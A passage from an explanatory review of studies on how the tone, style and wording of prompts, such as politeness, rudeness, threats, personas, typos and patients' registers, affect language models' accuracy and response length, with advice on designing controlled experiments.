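Dobariya and Kumar published the rerun in May 2026 alongside a much larger test. They took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test set, and added two tones. The sycophantic prefixes flatter the model at length, and the threatening ones include "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Sycophantic | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening | Spread |
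|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 12.5 |

(The spreads come from unrounded scores.)

Flash Lite again gave practically the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar had to test across questions, and they still found an effect of tone. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸ for the seven tones together. Compared with the neutral prompt, the model answered 59 fewer of the 570 questions correctly with flattery, 38 fewer with threats and 22 fewer with the very rude prefixes. All three drops remain significant after correcting for multiple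 comparisons. The polite, very polite and rude prefixes didn't differ reliably from neutral.

For the other three models, the published tests are again across runs, but GPT-5-nano's drop is large enough that the choice of test questions is very unlikely to explain it. The model answered 63 fewer questions correctly with threats than with the neutral prompt. It got about 100 wrong with the neutral prompt, so at most that many can have changed from wrong to right with threats, in which case 163 or 164 changed from right to wrong. Even that split, which would be the weakest evidence of an effect, gives a McNemar p-value of about 0.0001.

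Gemini 2.5 Flash is a different case. Its spread of 1.3 points is seven or eight questions, which would be significant under McNemar's test on one run only if no more than two questions had changed in the other direction. That seems unlikely, because the model's best and worst tones were 18 to 23 points apart in some subjects, including professional law and formal logic. Dobariya and Kumar acknowledge that this is only about two questions per subject, since each subject has ten. Still, swings of that size can produce an overall spread of 1.3 points only if gains in some subjects offset losses in others.

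The table also includes a real example of the interaction described earlier. GPT-5-nano leads GPT-4o by about one point with the neutral prompt, but trails it by 0.7 points with the very polite prefixes and by eight with the threatening ones. No tone is best for every model, since neutral is the best for both OpenAI models but the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does best with the threatening prefixes. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya later studied answer length in the same four models, this time requiring them to write out their reasoning, and found spreads of only 0.8 to 3 points.

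*Does Tone Change the Answer?* used prefixes and the standing instruction from the 50-question study on 1,446 questions in six subjects. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout with very polite, neutral and very rude versions of each question. The researchers again asked each question ten times in each tone, but this time they averaged the ten results for each question before calculating a confidence interval from the differences between questions. The intervals are therefore informative about new questions of the same kind.

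Four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were significant. In philosophy, very rude prompts scored about three points below neutral ones for both GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and very polite prompts scored two points below neutral for GPT-4o mini. In professional law, very rude prompts lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by about two points. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and 54 comparisons at the 5% level would produce two or three significant results by chance alone. The four results are therefore weak evidence on their own, but the direction is fairly consistent, with very rude prompts scoring lower than the alternative in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in only five. Very rude prompts also lowered Llama 4 Scout's score when the three humanities subjects were pooled, by 1.9 points with an interval from 0.7 to 3.1.

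"Not significant" can mean that an effect is small or that the test was too weak to detect it. The pooled intervals here are narrow enough to distinguish between the two. For GPT-4o mini in the humanities, the interval for the difference between very polite and very rude prompts runs from half a point in favour of rudeness to 1.6 points in favour of politeness. The four-point advantage for rudeness in the first 50-question test is well outside that range, although that test used GPT-4o, a larger model.

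### Large effects on single questions

A change in wording can have large effects on individual questions even when the average score hardly changes. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times on each question in each wording, which is enough to estimate the effect on every question separately.

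For GPT-4o, "Please" raised the success rate on one question by 61 percentage points and lowered it on another by 63. These were the largest differences among 198 questions. Chance would produce some large differences, but not ones this large with 100 attempts per wording. Across the whole benchmark, the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model got right in at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 of its attempts. Only one of the six resulting comparisons between the two wordings was significant. GPT-4o mini got 6.6 percentage points more questions right in a majority of attempts when the prompt said "Please". On the same measure, GPT-4o got four percentage points fewer right with "Please", but that difference was not significant.

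Politeness may not have caused these swings. The experiment did not compare prompts that differed only in neutral wording, and replacing "answer" with "solve" might have changed the results on individual questions just as much.

Later that year, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, found that threatening models or offering them tips had no meaningful effect on difficult academic benchmarks. Performance on individual questions again changed a lot, and they found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. Zhao and colleagues, however, trained a small program to choose an emotional prefix for each question. On new questions, it gave modest gains that were more consistent than those from using the same emotion for every question. Some of the changes on individual questions may therefore follow a pattern, though nobody can yet describe it.

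Tone's opposite effects on different questions largely cancel out in the average of a long benchmark, but a short one has too few questions to rely on this. If one question out of 198 swings by 60 points, the average moves by 0.3 points. In a test of 20 questions it moves by three, and in a subject with ten questions by six. Tone is therefore likely to affect subject scores and small special-purpose tests more than the headline figures suggest.

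### The experiments side by side

Most of these experiments included a very polite and a very rude condition, so their results can go on one scale. Positive numbers mean the model did better when the prompt was very rude than when it was very polite.

| Experiment | Questions | Model | Very rude minus very polite (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, English | 5,700 | GPT-3.5 | −8.1 |
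| | | GPT-4 | +0.7 |
| | | Llama 2 70B | −26.7 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, first test | 50 | GPT-4o | +4.0 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, rerun | 50 | GPT-4o | +0.4 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, MMLU | 570 | GPT-4o | +0.2 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 |
| | | GPT-5-nano | −2.3 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −5.6 |
| *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, humanities | 1,015 | GPT-4o mini | −0.5 |
| | | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.3 |
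| | | Llama 4 Scout | −1.4 |

The well-known advantage of rudeness comes from the smallest test. In the tests with hundreds or thousands of questions, very rude prompts never raise scores by more than a point and sometimes lower them by several. The rudest wordings also differ between studies. "You scum bag" with a threat attached is much harsher than "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" This may be one reason why the oldest study found the largest losses, though it also used the oldest models.

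The larger experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ordinary courtesy and mild rudeness usually change the average score by a couple of points or less. Insults, threats and heavy flattery can lower some models' scores by ten points or more while barely affecting others, and only testing shows which models are affected. Mehta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from ratings of qualities such as clarity and depth, not from right and wrong answers.

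Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on the frontier models of late 2026, so the evidence comes from smaller or older ones. The most recent strong model in a tone test seems to be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026), in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, gave it and two other models, Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma, coding tasks in five tones. The average mark for correctness was highest with neutral prompts, at 5.88 on a scale from 1 to 10, and 9% lower, or about half a point, with sarcastic ones. Because these marks are averaged across models, the weakest model could have dropped a lot and the strongest not at all.

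Better models don't necessarily ignore tone. Dobariya and Kumar concluded that they do from the near-perfect scores of GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 50 questions, but on the harder MMLU questions GPT-5-nano was one of the two most tone-sensitive models they tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the relation between tone and quality isn't stable from one generation of models to the next. A useful test of a new model would have to include plenty of questions that it sometimes gets wrong, because if the model answers every question correctly, the test can't detect an effect of tone.

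## Separating tone from length, instructions and answer format

A test with plenty of hard questions can show that a rude prefix changes a model's score, but not that the rudeness is responsible, because a rude sentence rarely changes only the tone. "Don't waste my time, just answer this easy one" also makes the prompt longer, requests a short response and suggests that the question is simple. Other rude sentences contain a threat or hint that the question is a trick. Any of these might change the response even in a polite prompt.

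### What seven prefixes contain besides tone

Kumar and Dobariya's July 2026 study of response length shows how hard it is to separate tone from other features of a prompt. Model providers charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) a model writes, so a tone that produces longer responses costs more. The researchers gave four models 570 MMLU questions with one prefix for each of seven tones, and repeated the test ten times. They kept every prefix between 18 and 25 words, so differences in prompt length could hardly explain differences in the responses. The prefixes' VADER sentiment scores ranged from 0.95 for the flattery to −0.77 for the threat. A standing instruction told the models to reason step by step and end with a line such as "CONCLUSION: B".

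Accuracy varied by only 0.8 to 3 points with tone, but length varied much more. These are the average numbers of tokens per response:

| Tone | Content of the prefix besides tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Calls the question a puzzle | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | Nothing obvious | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
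| Polite | Request for care | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | Request for a single letter | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | Ban on extra text, hurry, "basic" problem | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | Ban on commentary, hurry, "trivial" question | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | Hurry, penalty for a wrong answer | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

Kumar and Dobariya report that response length varied by up to 44.3%, which is the gap between the polite and neutral prefixes on Flash Lite as a share of the longer responses. As a share of the shorter ones, the gap is 80%. One of these prefixes asks for care and the other for a single letter, so the instructions may explain the gap, rather than politeness. Flash Lite wrote 35% more after the rude prefix than after the neutral one.

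The other three models wrote least after the rude prefix. GPT-4o, for example, used 17% fewer tokens than with the neutral prefix. But the rude prefix begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", so the reduction could come from the insult or from the ban on extra text. The ban also contradicts the standing instruction to reason step by step, so the length of a response partly depends on which instruction the model gives more weight.

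The table offers some evidence that the instructions matter. Three prefixes (neutral, rude and very rude) limit what the model should write. On every model, responses to these three were on average 8% to 19% shorter than responses to the other four. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the two groups don't overlap, with 725 to 800 tokens for the limiting prefixes and 895 to 942 for the rest. If insults alone shortened responses, the very rude prefix should have produced shorter responses than the rude one, but it produced longer ones on all four models. However, each tone was represented by only one sentence, so other differences between the sentences could be responsible.

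In November 2026 Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rude, threatening language "expressing urgency" leads to shorter responses and polite language to longer ones. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threatening prefix, which included a demand for an instant answer, produced the longest responses. Kumar also grouped rudeness, threat and urgency together, and the experiment did not test them separately.

### A few very long responses

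The averages may also depend on a few responses. With the polite prefix, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 837 tokens in one run and 1,066 in another. That 229-token difference is larger than the 217-token difference between its lowest and highest tone averages. The ten run averages form three clusters, near 845, 945 and 1,060. Raising the average of 570 responses by 100 tokens takes 57,000 extra tokens, so perhaps one response got stuck and ran on for about that long in some runs, and two did in others.

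If that is right, about ten such responses could produce the entire gap between polite and neutral on Flash Lite. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because Flash Lite gave the same results in every run. Median length would be a better basis for comparing tones, because a few extreme responses barely affect it.

### How brevity can cost accuracy

The instructions in a rude prefix could affect accuracy too. Flash Lite scored 88.2% with the neutral prefix and 85.3% with the rude one, a difference of 17 questions. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that the model got right only with the neutral prefix, which leaves eight that it got right only with the rude one. McNemar's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.005, which would be strong evidence for a single planned comparison. But with seven tones, this is the largest of the 21 differences between pairs of tones, and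 a simple correction for 21 comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.1.

In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. One question asks for the shape of thionyl chloride, a molecule with a sulphur atom in the middle. With the rude prefix, the model left out a pair of electrons on the sulphur and stopped at the wrong answer after 430 tokens. With the neutral prefix, it first reached the same wrong answer, then re-examined the bonding and corrected itself, using 1,280 tokens in all. A model that strictly follows a ban on extra text may well skip this check, and a polite request for a short answer might have the same effect.

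In another case, the question was incomplete. It consisted of the words "Cultural homogenization" and four options such as "1,3,4", but omitted the numbered statements that the options refer to. With the rude prefix, the model pointed out that the statements were missing and answered "Cannot be determined". With the neutral prefix, it also noted the omission, but then invented four statements and chose B. The scoring program marked the guess right and the more sensible response wrong. Kumar and Dobariya interpret the rude response as over-literal and averse to risk. Whatever the reason, the lost mark is not evidence that rudeness reduces the model's knowledge of business ethics.

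### The same models two months earlier

The largest effect in Dobariya and Kumar's May 2026 test of tone prefixes on MMLU nearly vanished in July. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model | May, neutral | May, threatening | July, neutral | July, threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 88.6 |
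| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 88.2 | 87.0 |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by eleven points in May and raised it by half a point in July. The effect also reversed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One possible explanation is that reasoning protects a model from tone, because a model that works through a problem has more chances to recover from a distraction. In July the models had to write out their reasoning before they answered. In May they apparently had to answer with only a letter, although Dobariya and Kumar quote that instruction only for their 50-question set and mention just "instructional text" for the MMLU questions. But GPT-5-nano can reason without showing it before it replies, so a letter-only instruction may not have stopped it from reasoning in May.

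The prefixes also changed. May's threats were of destruction and death, whereas July's single threat was that the model's "environment will be wiped". The May prefixes varied in length, with several for each tone and none for the neutral condition. Three models also ran with different settings. They used the defaults in May, but in July the researchers set their temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 and switched off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning. GPT-5-nano kept its default temperature both times, but OpenAI may have updated it in between.

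Dobariya and Kumar suggested in May that GPT-5-nano treats a threat as a possible attack and diverts effort from answering the question to guarding against the attack. The July result doesn't refute this, since the threat was milder and may not have triggered the same reaction. Refusals could also have lowered the May score without any loss of reasoning ability.

One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would take the neutral and threatening conditions from both studies and combine each with both answer instructions, letter-only and step-by-step. That makes eight conditions, or 4,560 requests for one run of the 570 questions, all with the same settings and the same version of GPT-5-nano. The likely cause would depend on where the large drop appeared:

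| Where threats cause a large drop | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| With letter-only answers, for both studies' threats | The answer instruction |
| With May's threats, under both instructions | The wording of the threats |
| Only with May's threats and letter-only answers | The two in combination |
| Nowhere | A change in the settings or the model |

The experimenters would also have to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

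### Hostility without a demand for brevity

Bennett (2026), in *Does Being Rude to AI Work?*, tested more directly whether rudeness saves tokens. He compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts on six models. When he separated the hostility from instructions to keep answers short, much of the apparent saving disappeared. This supports the suspicion that the July figures raise. However, Bennett published the test on the blog of Arize, a company that sells software for evaluating AI systems, so it deserves less weight than a replication by researchers with nothing to sell, and there doesn't seem to be one yet.

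The nearest academic study tested courtesy rather than hostility. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo rewrite real ChatGPT requests in the opposite tone. For example, it removed "Can you please" from "Can you please find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder?" and added "Could you please" to a bare command. They kept the 15,961 pairs whose versions differed by no more than five tokens, and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo.

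After an adjustment for prompt length, the polite versions produced responses about 14 tokens shorter, out of nearly 500. That is the opposite of what Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez, though the difference is only about 3%. The non-polite versions were mostly plain commands, so the result provides little evidence about insults. It suggests that when nobody asks for brevity, ordinary courtesy has little effect on length and doesn't necessarily increase it.

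Whether to separate rudeness from a request for brevity depends on the purpose of the test. People who are rude to a model often do want a short answer, so a test meant to predict a company's bill may be right to measure the two together, provided that its prompts resemble what rude customers write. A company deciding what to do about the bill needs to know the cause of the saving. If it comes from the request for brevity, the company can add that request to every prompt without the insults.

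### Controls for a tone experiment

The neutral condition needs a prefix as long as the others. Without one, it differs from them in length as well as tone, as in the May test. The neutral prefix must also contain no instructions, which rules out July's request for a single letter. Researchers can check lengths after writing the texts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which compared hedged, confident and neutral versions of written reasoning, found an average difference of only 1.5 tokens between versions.

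Experiments that reword the question itself also need an unemotional paraphrase to show the effect of rewording alone. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) tested 18 models on both emotional rewrites and unemotional paraphrases of problems. The emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, while the paraphrases caused no comparable drop.

Each tone also needs several wordings. If two equally neutral sentences typically produce scores a point apart, then a difference of 0.8 points between one rude and one polite sentence, like GPT-5-nano's spread in July, is no evidence that tone affects the score. With ten sentences per tone, differences between sentences would largely average out, and the experimenter could see whether most of the rude ones shift the score in the same direction.

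People other than the authors should then rate the prefixes. Kumar and Dobariya assigned the tone labels themselves, and VADER doesn't measure whether a prefix also requests a short answer. Raters could score each prefix for politeness, and separately for urgency, threat, requested length and how hard it makes the question sound. The prefixes should differ clearly in politeness and as little as possible on the other scales. Ratings can also show that a tone is less clear than intended. Dokme and colleagues' raters recognised the intended emotion in 87% of rewritten problems overall but in only 55% of the angry ones, where they often mistook the anger for disgust.

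Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, used a language model to make 400 spoken tasks sound frustrated. To limit what else changed, they barred the model from adding insults, threats, deadlines or new facts. They discarded 47 rewrites that had lost information, such as an answer option, and three experts checked the rest. Across eight models that take speech as input, the frustrated wording changed accuracy by between −3.9 and +2.6 points.

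Luo and colleagues also asked the models whether the speaker sounded frustrated. The models recognised frustration in 40% to 75% of the clips with frustrated wording. When the words were neutral and only the voice was frustrated, they reported it in at most 3.1% of clips, although human listeners judged the voice correctly about 65% of the time. Seven of the eight models kept their accuracy when the voice was frustrated, but this doesn't show that they would stay accurate if they detected the frustration.

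To separate tone from brevity, an experimenter has to cross them, which means testing every combination of the two. Here is an example with ten-word prefixes and invented average response lengths:

| | No limit on length | Request for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "This question comes from a set. There are four options." (300 tokens) | "This question comes from a set. Leave out extra text." (240 tokens) |
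| Rude | "You are hopeless at these things. There are four options." (294 tokens) | "You are hopeless at these things. Leave out extra text." (236 tokens) |

An experimenter who tested only the top left and bottom right prefixes would attribute a saving of 64 tokens, or 21%, to rudeness. The full table shows that the insult saves four to six tokens and the request for brevity saves about 60. Measuring accuracy in the same four conditions would show whether the insult or the request for brevity lowers it. Experimenters can cross tone with a threat or a remark about the question's difficulty in the same way.

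Finally, the experimenter must check that the scoring program finds answers equally reliably in every tone. Suppose a model solves 88% of the questions in either tone, but the program fails to find the answer in 2% of responses to neutral prompts and 5% of responses to rude ones. The scores would be 86.2% and 83.6%, a gap almost as large as Flash Lite's in July. Three of the six Flash Lite responses that Kumar and Dobariya print end with a letter in a box instead of the required "CONCLUSION" line. Their program evidently handled this format, since it marked boxed answers correct. They recorded how often the program found an answer but did not publish the rate. An experimenter should publish that rate for each tone, along with separate counts of wrong answers, refusals and unreadable responses, and check a sample of responses in each tone by hand.

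## Experiments that rewrite the whole request in another style

A patient's nervousness affects the wording of the whole message, so rewriting the entire request is closer to real use than putting one nervous sentence in front of an exam question. Several research groups have therefore rewritten requests to be casual, hesitant, polite or full of typing errors, usually with a language model. For example, "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" might become "hi, sorry if this is silly but whats the most paracetamol i can take in a day??"

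The second version reads like something a person might send, but it omits the words "for an adult". Asking the writer's age would therefore be an appropriate response, yet a scoring program that looks for a number would mark it wrong. Unlike adding a prefix, rewriting a request can change the question, so the reliability of these experiments depends on how well they check that the meaning stays the same.

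### Benchmarks in 1,200 voices

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, varied the style by describing people instead of styles. They took 100 short character sketches, such as a tour guide in Minnesota, and made twelve versions of each by adding a single attribute: a native language, a level of education, an age group, or a gender or sexual identity. A language model then rewrote the benchmark's texts in the words of each of the 1,200 personas. It was instructed to keep the key information, add nothing, and refuse if it couldn't do so.

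To control for the effects of rewording itself, the researchers compared each persona with one "well-versed in standard American English", whose texts had gone through the same process. They tested ten open-weight models on CoQA (questions about a passage), CosmosQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and DS-1000 (data-science programming problems).

| Benchmark | Spread across personas, by model | Average gap, best to worst quarter of personas | Qwen 3 32B, best and worst quarter |
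|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 27–55% | 20% | 0.14 and 0.12 |
| CosmosQA | 9–46% | 11% | 0.78 and 0.73 |
| DS-1000 | 43–80% | 28% | 0.18 and 0.12 |

(The CoQA scores measure similarity to the correct answer. The other two are accuracies.)

The paper reports the average gaps in percentage points, but they look like relative changes. Qwen solved 18% of the programming problems for the best quarter of personas, so its score could not have fallen by 28 points. It fell by six points, a third of its score. On CosmosQA, it lost five of its 78 points.

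Sorting 1,200 personas by score and comparing the top and bottom quarters will show some gap even if style has no effect. Agreement between models is better evidence of a style effect. On CoQA, personas that lowered one model's score tended to lower the others' too, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 but only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where the spread in scores must be either specific to each model or largely chance.

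The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, which Truong and colleagues attribute to the wide differences in ability between the models they chose. In their simulation of the crowded DS-1000 leaderboard, changing the mix of personas moved a model by up to 19 places in one direction and 14 in the other. But the simulation changed only that model's score and kept the others fixed. The real movements would probably be smaller, since a style that lowers one model's score on DS-1000 tends to lower other models' scores too.

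Fourteen personas fell in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them had the attribute "less than high school-educated". Only one in twelve of all personas has that attribute, so about one would be expected in the group by chance. The texts of low-scoring personas had simpler sentences and more hedging, while those of high-scoring personas were more academic and technical. Truong and colleagues stress that the texts for less-educated personas are a model's imitation of how people with little schooling write, which may differ a lot from how they actually write.

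### Systems that search before they answer

Many products search a collection of documents, then have a model answer using the passages they find. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) measured how rewriting a question affects each stage. They had GPT-4o mini make questions from four datasets less formal, less readable or more polite. In a fourth version, a program gave each word a 20% chance of a typo, and in a fifth, a translation system turned the questions into Afrikaans and back.

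The search program, or retriever, converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Cao and colleagues recorded how often the top five passages contained the answer and how often the answer appeared in the model's response. The table shows the relative losses with the ModernBERT Embed retriever, averaged over the four datasets. The last column is also averaged over nine open-weight models.

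| Rewrite | Loss in retrieval | Loss in final answers |
|---|---|---|
| More polite | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Less formal | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| Typos | 14.8% | 12.6% |
| Less readable | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Translated and back | 20.1% | 27.6% |

Much of the drop in final answer quality starts in the search step. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the rewrites lowered scores by an average of 22.5% with retrieval and 10.8% without it. Informal wording made almost no difference without retrieval. Testing a model without retrieval would therefore miss most of the problem in a product that searches.

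The right passage usually ranks lower rather than dropping out of the results. With typos, the retrieval performance of the study's second retriever, Contriever, fell 22.2% when only the top five passages counted and 12.0% when the top hundred did. Cao and colleagues recovered some of the loss by using another program to re-sort the retrieved passages, which improved retrieval by 16.6% for the rewritten questions and 7.4% for the originals.

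The measured effect also depends on the scoring rule. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, polite rewrites cut exact matches with the official answer by 44.6%, but the share of responses that contained the answer somewhere fell by only about 5%. The models mostly still gave the answer, with more words around it.

### Patients' messages

In medicine, a change of style could affect whether someone sees a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages to four models, including GPT-4, in nine ways. An "uncertain" version added words such as "maybe" and "kind of", and a "colorful" one added exclamations and words such as "really". Two versions swapped or removed gender markers, and the other five used typos, exclamation marks, extra spaces, all capitals or all lower case. Another model read each response and recorded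 whether it advised the patient to manage at home, to come in, or to have a test or referral.

The researchers counted only changes beyond those between repeated runs of the original message. Each of the nine alterations made advice about managing at home change more often, by 5.4 percentage points for capitals, 9.8 for uncertain language and 12.9 for colourful language. Colourful language also raised the rate of wrongly advising patients to stay at home by 5.9 points. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. But overall accuracy did not change, so other errors must have disappeared.

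The models tested in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are of a similar age or older. The study replaced medical terms with synonyms and reordered sentences, which changes the wording but hardly the tone. It concluded that models usually handle synonyms but often fail when the structure changes.

A human doctor might also react to hedging or excitement. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the same three decisions to 36 medical students, and concluded that gender and style changes affected the models more than the students. It measured this with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original case reveals about the answer to the rewritten one. This measure suits the comparison poorly because the models almost never recommended managing at home, and an answer that hardly ever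 varies carries little information. A model that recommends it in 2% of cases and never changes its answer when the case is rewritten would have a mutual information of 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in 40% of cases and switches in 15%, equally in both directions, would have 0.37 bits, and so would look steadier than the model despite changing more answers.

The best evidence on current models points the other way. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 real hospital cases and rewrote the patient's complaint and history in six registers: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Eight models diagnosed every version three times in Chinese and in English, which makes 115,200 requests. These are the lowest and highest accuracies across the six registers in Chinese:

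| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3% | 94.0% |

Xia decided in advance to treat results within three points of each other as equivalent. All the estimates for these five models fall inside that margin, but five of the confidence intervals for Qwen4-Max and GPT-6.2 Sol extend beyond it. For those two models, the data don't quite rule out a larger effect.

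The same responses also show how easily a scoring method can create an effect. Xia searched them for keywords from a list of each case's medical facts. The keywords appeared 37.1% of the time with neutral wording and 30.3% with poorly educated wording. The drop was highly significant, but nearly all of it came from the main symptom, which the model could report without matching the keyword. A list might say "retrosternal crushing pain", for example, while the model had echoed the patient's "heavy pressure in the chest". Xia's preferred measure, called semantic similarity, has a related weakness. It counts shared words or pairs of characters, so adding "not" to a piece of advice would barely change the score. Both measures are therefore weaker evidence than the diagnoses.

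Xia suggests that style matters in conversation, where it can change what the model asks next, but not when the model receives a complete record. Omar and colleagues (2026) did find that patients' communication style affected an AI agent's advice, in a setting Xia describes as conversational. But Gourabathina's team found changes in advice after single messages too. In their diagnosis tests, altered typing and gender markers reduced accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the model received a complete case description and 7.6 points in a conversation.

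Two other differences seem more likely to explain the disagreement. Xia's models are much newer, and they diagnosed common conditions with typical symptoms, which left little room for error. Whether to stay at home is often a close decision, so a small change in wording can alter the answer. Nobody seems to have tested the frontier models of late 2026 on that decision in several registers. *MedRoundsQA (2026)* offers a design that could also test the conversational explanation. A simulated patient answers a doctor model's questions from one fixed case report, and only the patient's manner of speaking and interacting changes.

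### When a style belongs to a group

People don't change their schooling or dialect between messages, so when a model handles a group's usual style badly, the same people get worse answers every time. This is unequal treatment, even if it looked like measurement noise. If everyone's wording varied at random from one message to the next, the losses would be spread over all users.

A benchmark can easily hide lower accuracy for users who write in a less common style. Suppose 90% of users write in a standard register and get right answers 85% of the time, while the other 10% write differently and get them 75% of the time. A benchmark written only in the standard register would report 85% accuracy, and one that matched the users' mix of styles would report 84%. The benchmark has to score each style separately to show that the smaller group gets 25 wrong answers per hundred questions while the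 larger group gets 15.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the style of a request affected five models' answers to 60 low-risk health questions. It varied formality separately from signs of health literacy, such as correct medical terms and an orderly account. A judge model rated how much important information each response left out, on a scale from 1 to 5. Colloquial wording made almost no difference (−0.003 points). Signs of low health literacy worsened the average rating by 0.117 points, equivalent to a one-point change in about one response in nine. This effect was small but went in the same direction in all five models. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in 230 responses, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

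Some of that gap may be legitimate. One of the 60 questions concerns the "osteoclast activation mechanism" in osteoporosis, and someone who has never heard of osteoclasts can hardly ask for the same thing in plain words. Xu and colleagues argue that simpler language is fine but every user needs the risks, thresholds and next steps. Their argument is persuasive for next steps, which were also slightly less complete, but less so for cell biology.

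The best-known study of dialect examined prejudice rather than answer quality. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave texts in African American English and Standard American English to models up to GPT-4 and asked them to judge the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted and sentenced them to death more often. Gourabathina and colleagues cite the finding as a warning for communication with patients.

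Those models are now several generations old, and the newer models Xia tested diagnosed patients about as well from dialectal descriptions as from neutral ones. But this doesn't show that the prejudice is gone. Xia found no strict English equivalent for the dialect vocabulary in the Chinese texts, so the English texts used colloquialisms, clipped sentences and regional expressions instead. A correct diagnosis is also weak evidence of how a model would judge the patient's character or job prospects.

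### Checking that a rewrite keeps its meaning

One objection to all these results is that the rewriting may have changed the content, in which case the model was right to answer differently. With the "uncertain" patients, for example, "I have chest pain" and "I think I maybe have some chest pain" differ in style, but also in how strongly they suggest that something is wrong.

The easiest check is a program that scores how similar two texts are. Cao and colleagues discarded rewrites that scored below 0.7 on such a measure. But a high score is only weak evidence that the meaning is unchanged, because related words count as similar even when they mean different things. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* used similarity scores to choose synonyms, and gives the example of replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (an instrument).

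Truong and colleagues instead used an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They gave it the rewritten passage, the question and the correct answer, and dropped the question if the answer no longer followed. For example, one original passage describes a neighbour named Nicole who bought a house "last October" and is now in Shanghai. The version in the voice of a low-scoring persona omits her name, changes "last October" to "a while back" and replaces Shanghai with China, so a question about any of these details would be unanswerable.

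The check shows only that the passage supports the official answer, not that it rules out others. In the same passage, the narrator can already say "hello" in Chinese and is now learning more words, starting with "thank you". The question asks for the first phrase the narrator learns. The official answer is "thank you", and the model that got it wrong said "ni hao", which means "hello". Many human readers might give that answer too.

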